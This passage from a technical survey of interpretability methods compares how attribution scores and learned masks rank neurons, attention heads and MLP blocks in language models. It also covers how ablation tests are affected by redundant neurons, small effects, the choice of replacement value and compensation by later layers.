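|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
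| Exact effect of replacing one component | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |

Integrated gradients can give a good or a useless ranking depending on the number of steps. On the task of naming the person who receives an object, it scored 0.25 in Qwen2.5 0.5B with five steps, about the same as a random ranking, and 1.37 with ten. Going from ten steps to thirty made almost no difference on average.

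RelP ranks near the bottom here, although it did best on neurons and tied for best on connections. One likely reason is that it treats attention weights as constants. On the same naming task in GPT-2 Small, RelP scored 0.25, and a variant that lets gradients pass through the attention weights scored 1.41. AttnLRP, a related method that includes the attention weights and also applies the half rule to attention, had one of the best scores in the table. A score that works for MLP neurons may therefore not work for heads and MLP blocks, or the reverse.

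Measuring the exact effect of replacing each component on its own involves no approximation error, but it still did worse than ten-step integrated gradients, probably because the test replaces many components at once. Integrated gradients changes all the components together, so it may capture joint effects that single replacements miss.

Weak gradient scores and the stronger methods ranked attention heads similarly, but their rankings of MLP blocks clearly differed.

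### Masks and memorised text

In 2023, Chang and colleagues made an early comparison of masks with dense scores, using two tests of memorised passages in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In the first, they planted a new piece of text in a model by training only a small, known subset of its weights, then checked how many of the corresponding neurons each method recovered. In the second, they zeroed the top-ranked neurons for a passage the model had memorised during ordinary training and measured how much of the passage the model forgot.

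They compared five methods: activation size, integrated gradients, exact ablation of one neuron at a time, and two kinds of learned mask. The methods ranked in a consistent order across the two tests, and the masks did well in both. This agreement matters because the first test has a known answer that doesn't depend on ablation.

Mask training is similar to the deletion test in that it also closes gates, but it has the opposite goal. Training produced a preserving mask, which can leave out redundant neurons, whereas the test removes the selected set. The good results suggest that the masks still included many neurons that the passage depended on, despite redundancy.

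However, even the best methods selected neurons that were not specific to one memorised passage, and removing them also affected other memorised text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan give a possible explanation in *Memorization Sinks* (2025). In a controlled setting, they found that memorised natural text becomes entangled with a model's general language ability, which makes it hard to remove after training. They proposed assigning each repeated passage its own set of neurons during training, so that researchers could later remove it with less damage. If a model stores a passage in neurons that it also uses for other text, no ranking can find a set of neurons whose removal affects only that passage.

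### A mask that ranks every neuron

The method in *Matryoshka Attribution* trains a mask to produce a full ranking, by learning a score sᵢ for every neuron. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random number k between 1 and one less than the number of neurons.
2. Set each gate to σ(sᵢ + c), choosing c so that the gates add up to k.
3. Run the model on a prompt. Give each neuron a mixture of its own activation and its activation on a paired prompt, with the gate as the share of its own.
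4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference in favour of the original prompt's answer.

For example, suppose three neurons have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With k = 1, c is about −1.11 and the gates are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With k = 2, c is about 1.11 and the gates are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every gate increases with k, so the same scores must work for sets of every size. The method therefore needs no penalty on the number of neurons, and no neuron gets a weight of exactly zero.

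The method is also closely related to integrated gradients. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that one step of ordinary gradient descent, starting with all scores at zero, gives on average a version of integrated gradients that puts more weight on the middle of the path and subtracts the average score. Later steps can differ from integrated gradients because they measure each neuron's effect with the other neurons moved by amounts that depend on the current scores.

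The researchers compared the methods on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using four verb-agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks. Each method had a budget of about 5,000 backward passes per task. The table shows averages over the eight tasks.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
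| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Hard Concrete mask | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| Mask with an L1 penalty | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka, k chosen uniformly | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, small k chosen more often | 3.90 | 0.62 |

Every learned mask beats every gradient score on CPR, and the Matryoshka method comes first by a wide margin. But a CPR of 6.22 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the selected neurons produced more than six times the original logit difference. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the difference and another subtracts 4, for a total of 1. Keeping only the first gives a faithfulness of 5. A ranking can therefore get a very high CPR by placing neurons that oppose the answer at the bottom. The measure in the earlier benchmark results penalises any distance from 1, so it would penalise this overshoot.

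CPR also favours the masks because it measures what their training optimises. Training increases the logit difference while some neurons take their values from a paired prompt, and CPR measures that difference after the same kind of replacement. The test uses new prompts and replaces each neuron either fully or not at all, so the masks' results don't simply reflect memorisation. The gradient scores use the same logit difference and pairs, but their rankings aren't adjusted according to the results of the intervention.

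The results for compactness are different. The older masks score far below every gradient method, probably because the researchers trained each mask with a single sparsity setting. Such training does little to ensure that the neurons are in the right order within a much smaller set. Matryoshka with its default setting scores slightly below integrated gradients, but it scores slightly above when training uses small values of k more often. The comparison doesn't include RelP for MLP neurons, although RelP had beaten a different version of integrated gradients on agreement sentences.

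To improve the older masks' results on whole heads and MLP blocks, Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained separate masks at many levels of sparsity. This took about 50 times as much computation as the Matryoshka method, and the average CPR was still 0.21 lower. On average, a larger L1 mask contained 97% of the components in a smaller one, and a larger Hard Concrete mask contained 90%. Because the masks were nearly nested, a single ranking could represent them quite well, at least for heads and MLP blocks.

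With learning switched off, the Matryoshka method had a CPR of 1.51 and a compactness of 0.60 for neurons, almost the same as integrated gradients. Learning with the default setting raised CPR to 6.22 but slightly lowered compactness, to 0.56. Training for ten times as long raised CPR to 7.00 and compactness only to 0.58. The extra training mostly helps the ranking find neurons that strengthen the chosen answer. It does little or nothing to help find a small set of neurons that is enough to keep that answer ahead of the alternative.

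## When can ablation decide between two rankings?

Ablation is the most direct test of whether the output depends on a set of neurons, but it doesn't always show which of two rankings is better. Neurons that can compensate for one another may all look unimportant when ablated one at a time, and most single neurons have effects too small to measure reliably. The result also depends on the value used to replace the activation and on how later layers respond.

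### Neurons that back each other up

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons that favour vowel-initial words after "an". In the six layers that contain these neurons, they zeroed every MLP neuron except the subset and the few neurons that influence a large share of prompts. They averaged the KL divergence from the original prediction over 100 prompts. The average was 0.06 with all six neurons kept and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so a test that removes one neuron at a time would find almost no effect.

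The table follows one possible ranking of the group, which starts with neuron 11888 in layer 14, neuron 3846 in layer 5 and neuron 14182 in layer 12.

| k | KL divergence with only the top k kept | KL divergence with the top k removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 3 | – | 2.20 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron can produce most of the group's effect alone, yet removing it changes almost nothing because the other two neurons in the table can replace it. Keeping only those two gives a divergence of about 0.2. A neuron's importance also depends on which others are missing. Removing the layer-5 neuron from the full group increases the divergence by about 0.01 at most, but removing it after the layer-14 neuron increases it by almost 0.6.

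Some of this redundancy may come from using KL divergence as the measure. Suppose each of the six neurons adds 1.6 to the log-odds of a vowel-initial word, which are 5 when all six are active. Removing one neuron lowers the log-odds to 3.4. The probability of a vowel-initial word falls only from 99.3% to 96.8%, and the KL divergence is 0.015. Removing all six lowers the log-odds to −4.6 and gives a divergence of 4.5. Each neuron has the same effect on the log-odds and none compensates for another, but the first removal produces only about 0.3% of the final divergence. A logit difference would show the full effect of each removal. Shilov and colleagues measured the subsets only by KL divergence, so their results can't distinguish this kind of redundancy from compensation between neurons.

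In their copying group, by contrast, removing just one of the seven neurons (6134 in layer 23) raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Here a single ablation would clearly favour a ranking that puts this neuron first.

Attention heads can also compensate for each other. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. Ablating a whole group of them did far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating its parts separately.

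### Effects too small to measure

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied the 250,880 MLP neurons of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step, and measured the average loss (negative log probability) on the tokens of the model's own reasoning about school mathematics problems. The median effect of a single neuron on this loss was 0.000024. A change the size of a rounding error moved the loss by about 0.0001, so the median effect was about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

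To check whether the ranking was reproducible, Mishra measured the effects on two separate halves of the data and compared the two orders.

| Neurons removed together | Spearman correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For larger groups, the correlation stayed above 0.8. Groups are easier to rank because rounding error is about the same whether a run removes one neuron or 100, while the effect of ablation usually grows with group size.

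For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra also compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each neuron separately. The sum was negative for every group, as if each removal slightly improved the predictions. But the effect of removing the whole group was positive for 45 of the 50 groups. Mishra concludes that single-neuron effects cancel out.

A small measurement error could produce the same pattern. If every effect is a difference from the same unmodified run, an error in that run enters the sum 100 times but the group effect only once. An error of 0.00002 would shift the sum by 0.002, almost as much as 100 typical effects added together. Such an error would also explain why the sum had the same sign in all 50 groups.

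A ranking can be useful even if the order of its individual neurons is unreliable. Mishra estimated neuron importance by attribution patching, which had a correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation effects in a check on single neurons. Yet removing the top 1% of neurons, about 2,500, raised the loss by 0.70, compared with at most 0.085 for random groups.

#### Why both findings can be right

Mishra advises against measuring the importance of single neurons, yet one neuron in the copying group has a very large effect. The two studies chose their neurons differently. Mishra's median describes a typical neuron, while Shilov and colleagues searched millions of prompts for groups with large effects, then tested each group's subsets on prompts where the group was already known to matter.

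They also measured different behaviours. Shilov and colleagues measured single predictions, while Mishra averaged over long passages of reasoning, which dilutes effects that occur at only a few tokens. For text that a model writes itself, the KL divergence at a token is roughly the expected rise in loss there. A divergence of 7.37 at one token in 100,000 would therefore add only 0.00007 to the average loss, too little for Mishra to detect. Removing one of the six "an" neurons adds at most about 0.01 to the loss at an "an" token. If "an" were one token in 400, the average loss would rise by about 0.000025, almost exactly Mishra's median.

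Averaging over the wrong tokens can make the problem worse. Mishra found that the loss on the final answer was already between 0.0001 and 0.004 in four models, because the reasoning before it usually states the answer. Ablation effects measured on the answer tokens therefore contain very little information. In two 1.5-billion-parameter models, removing the attention heads that looked least important for the answer tokens left accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower than removing those that looked least important for the reasoning tokens.

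Ablation can improve one reasonable measure of performance while worsening another. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that ablating some neurons improved the logit difference but lowered accuracy. Which ranking better predicts the effect of ablation could therefore depend on the measure.

### The value that replaces the activation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different kinds of ablation on one scale. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. Let a be a neuron's activation on the statement shown, and a′ its activation on the other statement in the pair. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

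λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its activation on the other statement.

For example, suppose that a neuron's activation is always 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones.

| Replacement value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|
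| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Average (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Activation on the other statement in the pair | −1 | −1 |
| Activation on a random statement | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |

On a true statement, zero ablation pushes the neuron past its usual value for false statements. On a false statement, it strengthens the neuron's signal instead of removing it.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can decide a comparison between two rankings. Suppose a second neuron has an activation of 1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, and that both neurons affect the output equally per unit of activation. The two neurons carry the same information, but on a true statement zero ablation changes the first by 3 and the second by 1, while mean ablation changes both by 1. Zero ablation would therefore favour a ranking by activation magnitude, which places the first neuron higher.

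Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. If the first neuron's activations on a pair were 3.2 and 2.8, replacing both with its mean activation of 2 would give a dose of −5 on the true statement. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 in their data. With random replacements, the dose varies from draw to draw, so a fair test needs many draws.

Another option, optimal ablation, replaces a neuron's activation with whichever constant does the least damage, so any remaining damage comes from losing the neuron's variation. This constant can't do more damage than the average. Optimal ablation would therefore also show almost no effect for the twelve neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B, where the average did practically no damage. Yavuz concludes that zero ablation and resampling give completely different results for these neurons.

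In many models, the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the top 1% of units for a range of grammatical phenomena in seven models. In five of them, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in those models were very close to zero, so the two interventions were almost the same. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages were far from zero.

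The baseline used to compute a ranking can also matter very little. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calculated RelP scores with a zero baseline and with the difference between paired prompts. The two rankings had the same top 50 neurons in the same order, and shared 944 of their top 1,024.

When two rankings are close, the value that replaces the ablated neurons' activations can change which ranking comes first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared how necessary the neurons selected by integrated gradients and by RelP were. Under zero ablation, integrated gradients scored 0.49 and RelP 0.50. Under mean ablation, integrated gradients still scored 0.49, but RelP scored 0.45. The largest changes were in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, where RelP's score fell from 0.49 to 0.36 in one and from 0.48 to 0.39 in the other.

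*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Its method looks for neurons specific to one language, and 63% to 72% of those it selected had a negative average activation in that language. Zero was within their normal range, so zeroing them did no detectable damage. Replacing their activations with the average for other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, produced the full effect. The researchers preferred this intervention because it matches how their method selects neurons, but that match may also favour their method over others.

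### Compensation by later layers

Researchers use the term self-repair for compensation like the Hydra effect. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda (2024) carried out the most systematic earlier study and traced self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier signal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

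Ahmad and colleagues found later neurons, which they call counterweights, that constantly push against an earlier neuron's signal. Suppose neuron X adds 1 to the output and a counterweight subtracts 0.4 in response. Ablating X also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the output falls by only 0.6. They argue that, at least in the cases they studied, this is why the model appears to repair part of the damage.

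To test this idea, they identified one or two neurons in each model that carried 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the true-or-false answer. They set these neurons to different levels and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer. The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the level, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on.

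Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the four models. The contribution of a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should instead stay flat and then rise. However, the experiment covered one task at one token position, and the researchers chose the directions because they were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so real backups may still exist elsewhere.

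If X always has a counterweight, its net effect is 0.6 in the unmodified model too, so ablation measures that effect correctly. If a backup switches on only after X is removed, ablation understates what X normally contributes. The gradient for X would be 0.6 per unit with the counterweight, but could be 1 with the backup.

Compensation can also change the order of a ranking. If a late neuron Y adds 0.8 and nothing compensates when it is ablated, X ranks above Y by direct effect (1 compared with 0.8) but below it under ablation (0.6 compared with 0.8). Late neurons have fewer layers after them that could compensate, so ablation may favour rankings that select them.

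*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses compensation to find backups. It ablates the main set of components, remeasures the importance of the others, and adds back those that have become important. A ranking computed only in the unmodified model would miss them.

### How to compare two rankings fairly

Suppose we want to know whether an L1 probe or activation difference finds neurons with more influence on hallucination. A fair test could have these steps:

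1. Use some of the questions to rank the neurons and the rest to test them.
2. Select the same number of neurons with both methods, and repeat for several set sizes. The L1 probe needs a different penalty strength for each size.
3. Remove each set. In separate runs, keep the set and remove the other neurons under test.
4. Repeat the test with at least two replacement values.
5. Do the same with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer, and with unselected neurons whose activations closely follow those of the selected ones.
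6. Measure the effect on hallucination and on unrelated tasks.
7. Compare the two methods directly on the same test questions.

Equal set sizes matter because removing more neurons doesn't always do more damage. Removing the six "an" neurons changes predictions more (a median KL divergence of 4.99) than removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same six layers (3.15).

Ablating large sets of neurons can also damage the model in general. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) ablated the most active neurons for two text-labelling tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. With k = 10, performance on the task fell, while accuracy on an unrelated set of questions barely changed. With k = 30 or more, accuracy on the unrelated questions fell substantially, even when the neurons were chosen at random.

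Matching layers is less straightforward, because choosing the right layers may be part of what makes a ranking good. Forcing both methods to use the same layers would remove that advantage. We can instead compare the effect of ablating each set of neurons with the effect of ablating random sets from its own layers, and report both the total effect and the difference.

Removal and retention tests can give very different results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested attention heads with relevance scores close to zero in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by just 5.6%, but keeping only these heads preserved 69.9% of the model's accuracy, so a retention test alone would have made them look important.

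*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) removed units from the top of each ranking down and from the bottom up, in five models. If a ranking is good, removing its top units should do a lot of damage and removing its bottom units should do little. Removing the bottom units generally did 100 to 10,000 times less damage with rankings based on gradients or relevance propagation than with rankings based on weights, activations or chance. With one ranking that combines weights and activations, removing the bottom units did more damage than removing the top units in two models.

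#### Controls

Ablating random sets of neurons shows how much damage comes from disturbing the model at all. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units, so most of the damage wasn't specific to the selection. Random sets vary in their effects, so the comparison needs more than one. Derogar Odolou and colleagues used 250 layer-matched random sets for each set size in their detection tests. If a selected set has a larger effect than all 250, the p-value is 1/251, or about 0.004.

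*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also compared its selected neurons with the same number of neurons that had unusually large weights. Ablating the large-weight neurons harmed Llama 3.1 8B, but ablating the selected ones made it collapse completely, so weight size can't fully explain the result.

A stricter control for an L1 probe is to ablate the unselected neurons that correlate most closely with the ones it selected. If this has the same effect as ablating the selected neurons, the probe has found a useful group, but its choice within the group was arbitrary. If the effect is smaller, the selected neurons influence the output in a way that the correlation doesn't explain. Cavus and colleagues proposed a control of this kind but did not run it.

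Testing the model on unrelated tasks after ablation shows whether a set of neurons affects the behaviour specifically. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this check in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models, they ablated the neurons for each task and tested the model on the other 45. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same area and 2.5 points on tasks in other areas. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

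Finally, ablation may not show which method is better even when both sets do better than random neurons. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that mean-ablating either of two sets of attention heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely separated them. Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy with 80% power also takes about 3,900 questions if the two ablated models differ in correctness on 5% of questions, but Cavus and colleagues used 500.

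### The closest existing comparisons

A brief search of recent papers found no study that compares ablating neurons selected by an L1 probe with ablating the same number from a dense ranking in a current generative model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues used a mask with an L1 penalty in their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, but they fitted it to the model's output rather than to labels.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* compared an L1 probe with a dense ranking of dimensions by their individual AUROC. The two selections had a Jaccard overlap of 0.05 to 0.19. For texts written by GPT-2, the sets contained 85 and 86 dimensions. The reported accuracy losses were 0.11 percentage points for L1 and 0.06 for AUROC, too small a difference to favour either method. For four of the other five text generators, the AUROC set was 4 to 13 times as large as the L1 set.

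It is also unclear which dimensions the researchers ablated. They say they removed everything outside each set, but the L1 figures are identical to those they report for removing the set itself. As in their other tests, they measured a separate probe's accuracy, not BERT's own output.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* made a better-controlled comparison in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of eleven tasks, it used several methods to select up to ten sparse-autoencoder features each, then ablated them on held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, ablating features selected by a gradient estimate of the intervention's effect changed the output more than ablating those selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. In most combinations, it also changed the output more than ablating features selected by activation difference.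 The advantage over correlation, rank tests and probe coefficients remained after the researchers divided each effect by the size of the change to the activations.

When ablating a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted the effect's direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a probe. However, the researchers designed the comparison of feature sets after seeing their main results. The study supports output-based scores over label-based ones, but it does not show how an L1 selection of neurons would perform, because it used features rather than MLP neurons and none of its methods was an L1 probe.
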